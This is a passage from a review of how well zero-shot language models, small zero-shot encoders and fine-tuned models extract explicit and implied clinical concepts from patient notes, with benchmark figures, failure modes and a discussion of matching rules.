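2. The planner notes facts that guide the search, such as whether there are several tumours, and draws up a list of small tasks.
3. The executor runs a short prompt for each task, with only the relevant section and the planner's notes. It returns an empty value if the fact is missing.
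4. The compiler merges the answers, combines repeated findings and standardises the result into 13 fields.

The tasks can run at the same time, and a developer can inspect the output of each step. Errors can still cascade, since the executor cannot find a margin measurement that the mapper dropped. *Bridging the Domain Divide* (2026) reports that all four general models in its tests invented section headings when splitting notes. A program can catch many of these errors by checking that every sentence of the report appears unchanged in some section.

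### Small zero-shot encoders

Some encoders can also handle new labels without further training, so they are an alternative to both general models and fine-tuned extractors. In *GLiNER*, Zaratiana, Tomeh and colleagues (2023) trained one on 44,889 passages that ChatGPT had labelled with about 13,000 entity types. Because the training covered so many types, the model learned to match a label's wording to a stretch of text.

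The encoder reads the labels, such as "symptom" and "drug", followed by the note. It produces a vector for each label and each word. For every span of up to 12 words, a small network combines the vectors of the first and last words into a span vector. The score for a span and a label is

φ(i, j, t) = σ(S_ij · q_t)

where S_ij is the vector of the span from word i to word j and q_t is the vector of label t. The dot multiplies the two vectors element by element and adds up the results. The sigmoid function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns the sum into a value between 0 and 1.

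The example note has 21 words and therefore 186 possible spans, so two labels require 372 scores. Suppose that, for "symptom", the dot products are 2.0 for "chest pain", 0.4 for "pain" and −3.0 for "Denies chest". These become scores of 0.88, 0.60 and 0.05. The program discards spans that score 0.5 or lower, keeps the highest-scoring span that remains, removes any spans that overlap it, and repeats. It returns "chest pain" with its position in the note and drops "pain", which overlaps it.

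Like a fine-tuned encoder, this design cannot invent text or produce malformed output. But the score covers only the type, so a separate step must establish that the chest pain is absent. *Just Pass Twice* (2026) adds that these encoders, which usually have under a billion weights, may hold less general knowledge than larger models, and that definitions work better than label names alone for rare concepts.

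A model that reads labels and text together becomes slow with long label lists, because its computation grows with the square of their combined length. *The Million-Label NER* (Stepanov, Shtopko and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with separate encoders for labels and text, which can compute the label vectors once and store them. With 1,024 labels, this made extraction up to 130 times faster.

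In *GLiNER-BioMed*, Yazdani, Stepanov and Teodoro (2025) trained versions of GLiNER for medical text on about 105,000 biomedical passages labelled by a language model. The best version scored a zero-shot F1 of 59.8 across eight collections, compared with about 49 for the best generative model they tested. The generative models had at most 70 billion weights, so the result may not hold for today's largest models. The best GLiNER version had a precision of 57%, so about four in ten of its extractions were wrong by the reference standard.

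### Typical failures

The model may omit a concept that appears in the note, and the string check can't detect this because it examines only what the model returned. If a note lists twelve home medicines and the model returns eleven, nothing in the output shows that folic acid is missing. In *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models for Schema-Constrained Clinical Information Extraction* (2026), the model left out the concept entirely in 382 of 485 misses and gave a wrong value in the rest.

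A model might add "hypertension" because the patient takes lisinopril, although the word appears nowhere in the note. Checking that each extracted string appears in the note catches this error. The check does not catch a model that extracts "cold" as an infection from "the patient felt cold", because the word is in the note.

A model may merge repeated mentions of a concept into one entry. This works when a report repeats the same tumour size three times, but it can also lose information. If a summary lists "Metoprolol 25 mg on admission" and later "Metoprolol 50 mg at discharge", a single entry with the 25 mg dose omits the current dose. The prompt should specify whether to return each mention or each distinct fact.

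**The output can be cut off at the token limit.** A long discharge summary may contain 80 items, and the output may stop after the 55th, before the discharge medicines. Repairing the incomplete JSON makes the list look complete. Most systems that run models report why generation stopped, so a program can flag the note and process it again in parts. Reasoning can also use up the limit. When Han and colleagues switched on reasoning for Qwen3.6-35B, the model reached the limit before answering for 310 of 433 sentences.

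**A model may assign the wrong assertion status.** In "No fever or cough, rash on both arms", it may extend the "no" to the rash. The mechanical checks still pass because the text and position are correct. Nghiem and colleagues' three larger models correctly labeled over 90% of the symptoms they found as present or absent, but they worked on a section of the note that consists mainly of symptom lists.

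A general model can give a medically sensible answer that breaks the local definition of a concept. Suppose a diabetes registry excludes diabetes that occurs only in pregnancy, and the model returns "gestational diabetes" as a case. Most doctors would accept the label, but the registry would wrongly include the patient. Adding the rule to the prompt may fix this, if somebody has written it down. In Pathak and colleagues' study, the general models reported "not identified" findings that the annotators had skipped, which gave them near-perfect recall but low precision on pleural invasion. Fine-tuning does not always remove the problem. *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition* (2026) describes a fine-tuned Llama model that labelled "Permian" as a location, although the annotation guidelines put adjectives derived from names in a miscellaneous category.

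## Accuracy on concepts written in the note

When a concept appears explicitly in a note, fine-tuned models have outperformed general models in most controlled comparisons. Their lead in F1 ranges from 0.07, on a fixed list of registry fields, to about 0.5, on a task with more than a hundred categories.

### Many narrow categories

Han and colleagues reported the widest gap between fine-tuned and zero-shot models. They fine-tuned two encoders on 1,672 sentences from published Japanese case reports and tested them on 433 sentences from 36 other reports. The encoders scored 0.836 and 0.841 under relaxed matching. They also tested nine open-weight models, with 1.8 to 70 billion weights, on the same sentences using a zero-shot prompt. The best, Google's MedGemma 27B, scored 0.337. It found about a quarter of the mentions, and more than half of what it returned was wrong. Two models added as a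 check, Qwen3.6-35B and GPT-OSS-120B, scored 0.300 and 0.265.

Fine-tuning on the same sentences reversed the order, and all eight models with at least 13 billion weights beat both encoders, scoring 0.882 to 0.914. The smallest model, with 1.8 billion weights, scored 0.833. Size made little difference among the eight larger models. Gemma 3 with 27 billion weights scored 0.907, and Llama 3.3 with 70 billion scored 0.914.

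The zero-shot prompt was hard because it listed 109 labels by name, such as "state-patient" and "judge-None-others", without defining them. The encoders could learn what each label covers from thousands of annotated examples. The zero-shot score of 0.337 therefore measures what these models can do from label names alone, and definitions would probably have raised it.

However, definitions do not close the gap for a small model. Win, Basilakis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Basics*, defined each of their 18 categories in the prompt and tested Llama 3 with 8 billion weights on English discharge summaries. It scored 0.181 zero-shot, 0.456 with six similar examples in the prompt, and 0.812 after fine-tuning on 7,446 sentences. The model was the same throughout, so the gain comes from the annotated data. In the zero-shot run, 7.75% of the extracted items had a type outside the 18 categories,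 compared with less than 0.1% after fine-tuning.

Most of Han and colleagues' zero-shot models missed more concepts than they invented, but Win and colleagues' model did the opposite. A hospital therefore can't assume that a zero-shot extractor will follow either pattern before trying it on its own task.

Badly formatted answers were only a minor cause of the low zero-shot scores. Constrained decoding, which forces a model's output to fit a schema, changed relaxed F1 by between −0.014 and +0.008 for seven of Han and colleagues' nine models. One of the two models that reason before they answer fell from 0.150 to zero when the schema covered its whole output, but reached 0.172 when the schema covered only the final answer.

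The limit on output length mattered much more. The test sentences contain 15,119 mentions, about 35 each, and a generative model has to write a label and a quotation for every one. With a limit of 900 output tokens, the eight larger fine-tuned models scored between 0.817 and 0.830, just below the encoders. With limits of 2,600 or 4,096 tokens, the same trained models beat both encoders.

The output reached the 900-token limit on about a fifth of the sentences, which held roughly half of all the mentions, about 80 per sentence. Apart from the limit, these sentences are only slightly harder than the others. One of the encoders, which has no output to cut off, found 80% of the mentions in them and 85% in the rest. Few clinical sentences contain this many mentions, though a whole discharge summary can.

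The fine-tuned models' lead over the encoders was also uneven. Med42, a medical version of Llama with 70 billion weights, scored 0.95 on drugs, while the encoder pretrained on clinical records scored 0.81. The encoder did better on increases in a measured quantity, scoring 0.81 to Med42's 0.67. Med42 found 92% of the patient's own findings but only 41% of those that the annotators attributed to someone or something else, which would include the father's heart attack in the example note.

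### Few-shot prompts and smaller category lists

General models come closer to the accuracy of encoders when there are fewer categories and the prompt includes a few examples. *Where do LLMs currently stand on biomedical NER* (Ye and Mitchell, 2026) compared four encoders, three pretrained on biomedical text, with five general models on five English collections. The general models were GPT-4o and four open-weight models with 8 to 24 billion weights. Each prompt contained 1, 3, 5 or 10 annotated examples. A search picked these from the training set for their similarity to the target text, so the few-shot models had access to the same annotated documents as the encoders.

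The best few-shot scores all came from prompts with ten examples:

| Collection | Best encoder | Best few-shot model | Mistral Small 3.1 after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCBI-Disease: abstracts, diseases | 0.891 | 0.745 (GPT-4o) | 0.869 |
| BC5CDR: abstracts, chemicals and diseases | 0.940 | 0.770 (Mistral) | 0.868 |
| MedMentions: abstracts, 21 types | 0.639 | 0.509 (Mistral) | 0.583 |
| MT-Samples: synthetic discharge summaries, problems, tests and treatments | 0.800 | 0.680 (Mistral) | 0.812 |
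| VAERS: vaccine safety reports, 4 types | 0.697 | 0.599 (GPT-4o) | 0.688 |

The encoders beat the few-shot models on every collection, by 0.10 to 0.17. Fine-tuning Mistral recovered most of the difference, and on the discharge summaries it narrowly beat the best encoder.

These figures overstate the accuracy of the weaker general models, because Ye and Mitchell left out documents for which a model returned unusable output. Gemma 3 returned unusable output for 48% of the MedMentions abstracts when the prompt contained ten examples. GPT-4o and Mistral did so for fewer than 3% of documents in any test, so the omissions have little effect on the table. Only these two models improved consistently with more examples. On NCBI-Disease, for instance, Mistral's score rose from 0.648 with one example to 0.724 with ten.

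The ranking is similar in Spanish, with a wider gap. *Evaluating Spanish Medical Entity Recognition* (Pan, Bernal-Beltrán and colleagues, 2026) used four collections, but only one, a set of 1,000 clinical reports, covers symptoms and other clinical findings. On that set, under strict matching, a fine-tuned encoder scored 0.635, the best fine-tuned large model scored 0.436, and Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.363 with five examples and about 0.30 zero-shot.

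Pan and colleagues also found that fine-tuning a large model can fail badly. On a dataset with 22 types of personal identifiers, the best fine-tuned large model scored 0.002, against 0.767 for an encoder and 0.650 for few-shot Llama. The large models often found the right text but gave it the wrong type, because many types appeared only a few times in the training notes. Pan and colleagues had attached a tagging layer to these models instead of training them to write a list. A generative model processes text from left to right, so when it tags "MI" in "MI ruled out", it has not yet processed "ruled out". This probably put the large models at a further disadvantage to the encoders, which use the words on both sides.

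In German emergency notes, the systems differed most in how well they found negating words. Diaz Ochoa, Layer and colleagues (2025), in *Optimized BERT-based NLP outperforms zero-shot methods for automated symptom detection*, annotated 150 notes from a Stuttgart hospital and ran every model on the hospital's own servers. On symptoms, their fine-tuned encoder had a strict F1 of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for GLiNER, a small zero-shot encoder, and 0.29 for Mistral-Nemo, a general model with 12 billion weights. On negating words, the scores were 0.78, 0.32 and 0.13. They describe the Mistral prompt as zero-shot, but it contained worked examples. They tested on only about 23 notes (15%), so small differences in score mean little, but these differences are large.

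Elvas and Carvalho describe another German study that tested four small instruction-tuned models with up to about 12 billion weights. All four scored between 0.178 and 0.228, with fairly high precision and very low recall. Agreement between human annotators was 0.868 on the pathology reports and 0.720 on the radiology reports.

### Cases where encoders lost

In two comparisons, a general model matched or beat a fine-tuned encoder. *Supervised Fine-Tuning or In-Context Learning* (Baroian, 2025) used 1,250 posts from a forum where patients review medicines. Three encoders scored between 0.605 and 0.645. GPT-4o scored 0.831 with a short few-shot prompt, 0.787 with a longer one, and 0.871 after fine-tuning on 100 examples. Patients describe side effects in everyday language, such as "felt blank", which may suit a general model better than clinical shorthand does.

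Baroian doubts the comparison. Other researchers had scored 0.66 to 0.68 with similar encoders on the same posts, and he had found few published results for large models to check his own against. He also did not tune the encoders' training settings. He prompted GPT-4o to return exactly one label per word piece, but it did not always return the right number. One missing label would shift every label after it, so GPT-4o's high score is surprising.

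The second case is text on rare diseases. In *Leveraging large language models for rare disease named entity recognition*, GPT-4o mini scored 0.702 zero-shot on the names of rare diseases, almost the same as the 0.704 an earlier study reported for a clinical encoder. It scored 0.776 with examples and 0.837 after fine-tuning. On other diseases, it scored 0.518 with examples and 0.702 after fine-tuning, while the encoder scored 0.491.

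In both cases the best result still came from fine-tuning, but of a large model. These results are therefore evidence against choosing an encoder by default, and weaker evidence that annotation can be skipped.

### Registry fields

A cancer registry needs the size of a tumour, but usually doesn't need to know where the report states it. Pathak and colleagues designed their comparison around this need. They annotated lung pathology reports for 13 fields from the College of American Pathologists' reporting guidelines, trained the clinical encoder GatorTron on about 200 reports, and tested on 53 others. They compared it with five general open-weight models of 8 to 120 billion parameters, which used the four-step zero-shot workflow described in the previous section.

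GatorTron scored 0.960. The best general model, GPT-OSS-20B, scored 0.893, and the others ranged from 0.831 to 0.883. GPT-OSS-20B missed 33 facts to GatorTron's 15, but it returned 115 false entries to GatorTron's 38, so most of the gap is in precision. The result depended heavily on the field:

| Field | GatorTron | Five zero-shot models |
|---|---|---|
| Pathologic stage | 0.970 | 0.915 to 0.994 |
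| Histologic type | 0.991 | 0.895 to 0.991 |
| Histologic grade | 0.980 | 0.941 to 0.980 |
| Margin status | 0.980 | 0.929 to 0.952 |
| Tumour site | 1.000 | 0.712 to 0.919 |
| Tumour size | 0.931 | 0.690 to 0.849 |
| Lymph nodes examined | 0.986 | 0.561 to 0.911 |
| Lymph nodes involved | 0.852 | 0.667 to 0.772 |
| Lymphovascular invasion | 0.967 | 0.714 to 0.857 |
| Visceral pleural invasion | 1.000 | 0.308 to 0.348 |

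The general models did best where the report uses a standard term or code, such as "pT2a N0" for the stage. They did worse on numbers. A report may contain several measurements and node counts, and the model has to choose the one that belongs in the field.

Several scoring rules helped the general models. Pathak and colleagues counted each fact once per report, so models were not penalised for merging repeated mentions. They treated "70 mm" and "7.0 cm" as the same answer, and "G2" and "moderately differentiated" as the same answer. They dropped five test reports in which the annotators had marked nothing, where any extraction would have counted as false. They also ignored answers such as "not identified" when the annotators had left the field blank for node counts or for tumour invasion of the lung's lining or vessels.

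The reference standard helped GatorTron, which had learned the annotators' habit of not annotating negative findings. The rule about blank fields apparently did not always offset this, since Pathak and colleagues still attribute the general models' low scores on pleural invasion to that habit.

The published scores allow a rough estimate of how much the annotators' habit lowers GPT-OSS-20B's score. If the model found every true case of pleural invasion, its score of 0.308 on that field would mean it made 18 false entries and four true ones, or 36 false and eight true. Removing the false entries would raise its overall F1 from 0.893 to between 0.90 and 0.92. The habit therefore accounts for part of the gap with GatorTron, which would still lead.

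### Newer closed models

The closed models in these comparisons, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, both date from 2024. *PrionNER* (2026) tests GPT-5.4 and Gemma 4 zero-shot with exact matching, but on biomedical literature about prion disease, a rare brain disorder, rather than patient notes. Born and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6 on discharge summaries, but their reference standard came from a competing product.

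Researchers have mostly measured the gap between zero-shot and fine-tuned models on clinical notes with weaker models than a hospital can now use, so the gap has probably narrowed. In Ye and Mitchell's tests, Mistral Small 3.1, from March 2025, beat Llama 3.1, from July 2024, by 10% to 60% depending on the collection, although it has three times as many weights. Better models should misread notes less often, but they still won't have information about local labelling rules that the prompt leaves out.

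### The dispute over exact matching

Critics of exact matching argue that it rewards a model for copying one annotation team's habits. The fine-tuned model learns from the team's training notes where a mention should start and end, and is then tested on notes the same team annotated. A general model may return a phrase that doctors would accept and still be scored as wrong.

When two annotators independently marked 20 of Diaz Ochoa and colleagues' German notes, their strict F1 against each other was only 0.56. One would mark "Rückenschmerzen" (back pain) as a single symptom, while the other marked the back and the pain separately. They agreed on common rules before annotating the other 130 notes, and the fine-tuned encoder later scored 0.66 overall. The two figures are not directly comparable, but the model probably learned the team's conventions as well as the medicine, because it agreed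 with the reference more closely than the two annotators had agreed with each other.

Win and colleagues labeled the discharge summaries with Amazon's medical extraction service, and clinicians then corrected its output, so the labels still reflect the service's rules. The fine-tuned Llama could learn those rules from thousands of examples, while the zero-shot version had only the definitions.

Strict boundaries lower everyone's scores, including those of encoders. Elvas and Carvalho cite a clinical encoder that scored 0.785 on MT-Samples under exact matching and 0.901 under relaxed matching. What matters for the comparison is how much of the gap disappears when researchers relax the rule:

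- In Han and colleagues' test, the best zero-shot model trailed the better encoder by 0.59 under exact matching and by 0.50 under relaxed matching.
- In Diaz Ochoa and colleagues' test, accepting any overlap and ignoring the type halved GLiNER's deficit, from 0.19 to 0.09. Mistral-Nemo's barely moved, from 0.41 to 0.39.
- Ye and Mitchell counted GPT-4o's errors on MedMentions by kind. If all 5,657 boundary errors had counted as correct, its F1 would have risen from 0.48 to about 0.63. That is roughly what the best encoder scored under exact matching, and relaxed scoring would raise the encoder too.

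Boundary differences thus explain some of the gap, and more of it for the better zero-shot systems. But relaxed matching still depends on which concepts the annotators chose to mark. GPT-4o's most common error on MedMentions (9,855 cases) was extracting something the annotators had not marked. Some of these extractions are real mistakes, but others may be valid concepts that the annotators left unmarked, and only a person reading the text can tell which.

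The best reply to the critics is that registries also depend on fixed conventions, so an accurate answer for a registry has to follow them. Pathak and colleagues define tumour size as the greatest dimension of the invasive part of the tumour. If a report gives a total size of 3.4 cm and an invasive part of 2.1 cm, a model that returns 3.4 cm has quoted the report correctly but moved the tumour from stage T1c to T2a. A registry that used the total size in some years and the invasive size in others would show a false trend.

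Exact matching is justified only for annotation conventions that someone relies on. For harmless boundary differences, such as an extra "severe", relaxed matching is fairer. Skipping negative findings is harmful, because a blank field does not show whether the pathologist looked for invasion. A fine-tuned model that copies this habit gets a high score for repeating the fault. A registry should therefore check that the annotators followed the registry's rules before trusting an exact-match score.

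### Conditions under which fine-tuning wins

Fine-tuning needs enough annotated text for the number of categories. Ye and Mitchell reran their MedMentions comparison with small training sets and found that the ranking flipped. Mistral was not fine-tuned here and drew its ten prompt examples from the same small set:

| Annotated abstracts | Three biomedical encoders | Mistral with ten examples |
|---|---|---|
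| 20 | 0.332 to 0.370 | 0.433 |
| 40 | 0.365 to 0.411 | 0.449 |
| 100 | 0.464 to 0.502 | 0.454 |

They put the crossover at about 60 abstracts. MedMentions has about 45 marked concepts per abstract, so 60 abstracts contain about 2,700, spread over 21 types. A hospital whose notes contain fewer concepts would need more documents, and one with fewer categories would need fewer. Diaz Ochoa and colleagues' encoder beat its rivals with fewer than 130 training notes, but it had only three main types to learn. The crossover is uncertain because it rests on one collection and 40 test abstracts, and it should rise as general models improve.

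The training labels also have to be reasonably clean. Ye and Mitchell had general models annotate the MedMentions training set, then removed wrong labels in steps to vary the share of errors. BioLinkBERT, the best encoder in the earlier disease test, scored about 0.59 with 10% wrong labels and between 0.455 and 0.521 with 50%, depending on which model had made the errors. The scores of few-shot GPT-4o and Mistral fell much less when their prompt examples came from the same faulty labels. Ye and Mitchell conclude that general models can do better when labels are this poor, but at 50% the encoder still scored higher with labels from three of the four annotating models. At 60%, few-shot Mistral scored higher with labels from both of the annotating models they could test.

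With enough clean labels, fine-tuning helps most when there are many categories, when the categories follow local rules, or when the user needs exact positions in the text. In these cases, a large generative model can beat an encoder, as in Han and colleagues' test, if it has enough examples of each category and a high enough output limit to write the full list. Fine-tuning helps least with facts that reports state in standard terms, such as histologic type and cancer stage, where a zero-shot model can already match a fine-tuned one.

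## Accuracy on concepts the note only implies

A fine-tuned encoder that tags spans of text cannot return a concept that the note only implies. In the example note, it can label the BMI and haemoglobin as measurements, but it cannot return the obesity and anaemia they imply. A developer can write rules for a few measurements, such as recording obesity for any BMI of 30 or more. Rules are harder to write when the evidence is a list of drugs, or a description such as "clumsy on finger-to-nose testing", which implies ataxia (poor coordination).

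An encoder can still do this task as a classifier. It processes the whole note and gives each concept on a fixed list a probability, so it doesn't need to find a span. But its training notes have to cover the many ways a doctor can imply each concept. A general model may already link calcium acetate to dialysis because its training text included medical literature.

Implied concepts are also harder to extract when the evidence for them is far apart in the note. In one case from Yang and colleagues, the concept is a biopsy of a thoracic vertebra through the skin. The summary lists a "T11/L1 kyphoplasty", an injection of cement into two vertebrae, which surgeons usually do through the skin. The plan, 1,446 tokens later, mentions a pending pathology result for a bone biopsy of the same vertebrae. A model has to combine the route from the first passage with the biopsy from the second. An encoder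 with a 512-token limit could not process both passages at once. GPT-5 had the whole summary and still missed the concept.

### MedicalBench

Yang and colleagues built their benchmark, MedicalBench, around concepts that the note only implies. It contains 823 pairs of a discharge summary and a candidate concept. Annotators with medical training accepted 352 of the concepts as supported and rejected 471. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 have the highest F1 at 0.62, followed by Gemini 3 Pro at 0.61, GPT-5 at 0.56 and GPT-4.1 at 0.47.

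F1 is a poor measure here because 43% of the pairs are positive, so a program that always answered "yes" would score 0.60. The leading models are more useful because their precision is about 0.62, compared with 0.43 for that program, but they miss more than a third of the supported concepts.

The fine-tuned comparator is PLM-ICD, an encoder with about 125 million weights. It gives each concept a score, and its precision and recall depend on the threshold for a "yes". The area under its precision-recall curve, which covers every threshold, is 0.55. Random scores would give about 0.43 and perfect ones 1. The area is not comparable with an F1 score, but the curve allows models' precision to be compared at the same recall. GPT-5 and several newer models have higher precision than PLM-ICD at the same recall. Older or smaller models, including GPT-4.1 and o3, generally do not.

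The selection of cases put the general models at a disadvantage. Yang and colleagues started from the billing codes for each admission and looked for codes that both GPT-4o mini and o3 had classed as unrelated to the summary. The positives are therefore mostly concepts that two earlier language models had missed, while PLM-ICD was not used in the filter. Newer models that tend to miss the same concepts score lower as a result, so their lead over PLM-ICD may be larger on ordinary notes. The filter did not exclude every concept o3 could identify, since o3 itself later scored 0.45. Either its answers vary between runs or some easier positives remained.

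MedicalBench also supplies the candidate concept. Judging whether a summary supports kidney failure is easier than listing all the patient's diagnoses, because the model knows what to look for. A registry for one disease can ask this kind of question, but a hospital that wants every diagnosis would have to ask about a long list of concepts, and false positives would accumulate. GPT-5 wrongly accepted 102 of the 471 unsupported concepts, or 22%. Many of these were deliberately confusable, so the rate should be lower for random concepts, but even a 2% rate would add ten false diagnoses per note if the list had 500 unsupported concepts.

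The wording of the prompt made a large difference to GPT-5:

| Prompt | Supported concepts found (of 352) | False positives (of 471) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction to look for implied evidence | 85 | 86 | 0.33 |
| With the instruction | 175 | 102 | 0.56 |
| With the instruction and reasoning cues | 241 | 77 | 0.72 |

Without the instruction, GPT-5 classified 470 of the 823 pairs correctly, one fewer than a program that always answered "no". The shorter prompt also replaced the three categories (explicit, implicit and unrelated) with a yes-or-no question, so the instruction may not explain the whole difference.

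The reasoning cues are sentences stating, for example, that a low haemoglobin level indicates anaemia. Yang and colleagues paraphrased them from evidence that an earlier step had retrieved. The cues already contain the inference, so 0.72 is roughly what GPT-5 could reach if a separate step found and interpreted the evidence well, not a plain zero-shot score.

### Common conditions across whole notes

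Common conditions are easier to identify. *Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models* tested 46 models, the newest from around the start of 2025, on 180 notes from the US National Institutes of Health and 200 from a Boston hospital. The researchers asked the models about 29 conditions, one at a time, including hypertension, obesity and drug abuse. Some conditions appear in the notes by name and others only through a drug or a test result, and the study does not score the two groups separately.

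Twelve models had an F1 above 0.70, including Llama 3.3 70B at 0.725 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 0.722. Answering "yes" every time would have scored only 0.26, because few of the conditions are present in any one note. Models with similar F1 scores made different errors. GPT-4 had a precision of 0.83 and a recall of 0.61, while Llama 3.1 70B had a precision of 0.65 and a recall of 0.79. Llama's higher recall suits a registry whose staff check every new entry.

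Accuracy varied widely by condition. The Claude and GPT models scored about 0.93 on hypertension and 0.77 on drug abuse, although only nine notes involved drug abuse. The two open-weight families, whose averages include many very small models, averaged 0.77 and 0.80 on hypertension but 0.12 and 0.18 on drug abuse.

The reference standard is weak for implied conditions. A medical student labelled the NIH notes and a first-year radiology resident labelled the Boston notes. Each note had only one annotator, although a senior radiologist spot-checked the work. Peptic ulcer disease was labelled as present in 4% of the NIH notes and 24% of the Boston notes. The patients and types of note differ, but the two annotators may also have interpreted indirect evidence differently. The study did not include a fine-tuned model for comparison.

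*Note-Level Phenotyping of Multiple-Sclerosis Notes by a Large Language Model* (Hier, Srinivasula and Carrithers, 2026) addressed both gaps on a smaller scale. A pre-medical student and a senior neurologist each labelled the same 100 notes for 17 categories of symptoms and signs, such as weakness and gait impairment. They disagreed on 165 of the 1,700 decisions, and the neurologist settled those. GPT-5.2 had a zero-shot macro-average F1 of 0.80, with recall of 0.92 and precision of 0.73. Llama 3.1 8B came second among the automated methods.

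BioClinical ModernBERT, the encoder from Sounack and colleagues, scored well below both. Hier and colleagues fine-tuned it on only 80 notes at a time, and several categories had few positive examples. They attribute its low score to the shortage of training notes and warn against treating it as a limit of encoders.

GPT-5.2 missed 22 labels and added 83 that the reference standard lacked. Hier and colleagues reread those 83 and judged that 45 were probably right and that the annotators had overlooked the evidence. The others included symptoms the model had inferred from a drug or weak indirect evidence, and past symptoms it had recorded as current. They did not review the 22 misses, so the review could only raise the model's score.

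### Where the annotators' rules decide

A discharge summary can also imply a task for after the patient goes home. For example, a sentence may record that doctors started warfarin, a blood thinner, and set a target INR, a measure of how slowly the blood clots. The sentence describes what doctors have already done, but someone has to keep testing the patient's blood. *Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models for Post-Discharge Clinical Action Extraction* (Dalmia, Mantravadi and Desikan, 2026) compared five general models with two fine-tuned BERT encoders on 100 summaries, and the general models often missed sentences like this one.

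The first step was to find the 11% of sentences that contain a follow-up action. The better encoder scored 0.866, GPT-5.2 scored 0.813 and Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.801. Dalmia and colleagues report that GPT-5.2 beat the encoder at this step by 0.895 to 0.668, but those two scores measure different things. The GPT-5.2 score is an average over sentences with and without an action, and the sentences without one are easy to classify. The encoder score is an average over seven categories of action.

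In the second step, assigning those categories, the better encoder averaged 0.668 and GPT-5.2 averaged 0.570. GPT-5.2 came close to the encoder on laboratory follow-up (0.733 against 0.745) but scored much lower on medication follow-up (0.405 against 0.668).

Some of that deficit comes from the labels. In one discharge list, the annotators marked two antibiotics as medication follow-up but not the aspirin or the enalapril. They may have done so because someone must check when a short course ends, but they also marked a sentence about an antibiotic change that was already complete. The encoders could learn part of this pattern from their training notes. The software also sent the general models 15 sentences at a time, which sometimes separated a list of drugs from its heading. Most of these models could have processed a whole summary at once.

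Frydman-Gani, Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Large Language Models for Psychiatric Concept Detection*, isolated the effect of fine-tuning by testing the same eleven open-weight models with and without it. They used Spanish notes from a Colombian psychiatric hospital, with 1,477 notes for training and 358 for testing, and scored 109 concepts. The task was to detect mentions, including loosely worded ones, so it falls between tagging and inference. "Bathed the other day", for example, is evidence of poor personal hygiene. These are the macro-average F1 scores for five of the models:

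| Model | Zero-shot | Up to five example phrases per concept | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small (24 billion weights) | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| Qwen2.5 (32 billion) | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3 (70 billion) | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| Aya (35 billion) | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.86 |
| Aya (8 billion) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.83 |

Fine-tuning mainly reduced false positives. It raised Mistral Small's precision from 0.57 to 0.90 and its recall from 0.76 to 0.85. Patterns written by hand from the same training notes scored 0.85 on the 88 concepts they covered, significantly better than every model without fine-tuning. All eleven models date from early 2025 or before, and their training text probably included much less Spanish than English, so newer general models may do better.

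The benefit depended on how consistently doctors worded a concept. "Hypothymia", or low mood, had at most 15 annotated examples, but the notes nearly always used similar words, and its average F1 rose by more than 0.7. "Poor response to psychotropic medications" also had few examples, each worded differently, and its F1 barely improved. Implied concepts resemble the second case because the evidence takes a new form in each note, so a few examples may teach a model little about them.

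The fine-tuned models kept most of their accuracy at a second Colombian hospital, where their scores fell by 0.02 to 0.16. Mistral Small's score fell from 0.86 to 0.81. Frydman-Gani and colleagues also fine-tuned a version of Mistral Small on 1,223 synthetic documents that another model had written around the annotators' phrases. That version scored 0.79 at the first hospital.

### Fine-tuning on a very large collection

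With enough examples, a fine-tuned model can also beat general models at inferring concepts. *EarlyDx* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used records from emergency visits that ended in a hospital admission. The model receives what was on record at admission, such as vital signs, home medicines and imaging reports, and lists the diagnoses. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a version of Qwen3.5 with 4 billion weights on 113,814 visits. On diagnoses that the early evidence supported, it scored an F1 of 0.51, compared with 0.40 for GPT-5.5, the best zero-shot model. ClinicalBERT, an encoder fine-tuned on the same visits, scored 0.23, lower than all four general models.

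The fine-tuned model had the highest precision of the models. It returned about 1.2 diagnoses per visit, close to the reference standard's 1.4, while GPT-5.5 returned 3.4 and Claude Opus 4.8 returned 5.8. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 found 77% and 83% of the supported diagnoses, compared with the fine-tuned model's 54%, but added many that nobody had billed. A clinician who worked from the same records also listed too many and scored only 0.31. The fine-tuned model had therefore learned both to infer diagnoses and to match how few the hospital's billing staff record.

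Li and colleagues also report that their model recovered 56% of the diagnoses that the record never names, against 9% to 31% for the general models. The record names 43% of the supported diagnoses. The general models found at most 65% of those and 31% of the rest, so their overall recall could not exceed 46%. This conflicts with the 77% reported for GPT-5.5, so the F1 scores are safer evidence.

Different uses would favour different models. On six urgent conditions, including sepsis and stroke, the fine-tuned model found 54% of cases with 78% precision. Claude Opus 4.8 found 85% of cases, but only about a quarter of its warnings matched a recorded diagnosis. Despite its lower F1, Claude Opus 4.8 may be more useful for alerts that a doctor reviews immediately.

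### Records that do not settle the question

Most of these tests accept only "present" or "absent" as answers, but a record often supports neither. One MedicalBench summary reports that a heart attack "cannot be excluded, though less likely" than another heart condition. GPT-5 marked "old myocardial infarction" as supported, although the summary described the heart attack as a possible current event, not a confirmed past one.

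*CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 systems, each a model with tools for searching a patient's whole record, on 750 questions. The systems could answer yes or no, or decline to do so by answering "lack of data" or "medically ambiguous". One question is whether a patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The answer is "lack of data" if the record has no measurement of creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, in that period. It is "medically ambiguous" if the patient is on long-term dialysis, because the usual thresholds do not apply.

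All 16 systems answered too readily. Although they could answer "lack of data", they gave a definite answer to between 21% and 55% of the questions that the record could not settle. They also answered "lack of data" to between 7% and 17% of the questions that the record could settle. When they gave that answer, they were right 46% to 67% of the time.

One patient had cirrhosis, confusion due to liver failure, and fluid in the abdomen. Nobody had sampled the fluid, so the record could neither confirm nor exclude an infection there. Thirteen systems still gave a definite answer, with stated confidence between 78% and 100%, and seven of them answered that there was no infection. GPT-5.6 Sol identified the missing test but still answered "no". Three systems correctly answered "lack of data", but their reports met none of the criteria for a sound investigation.

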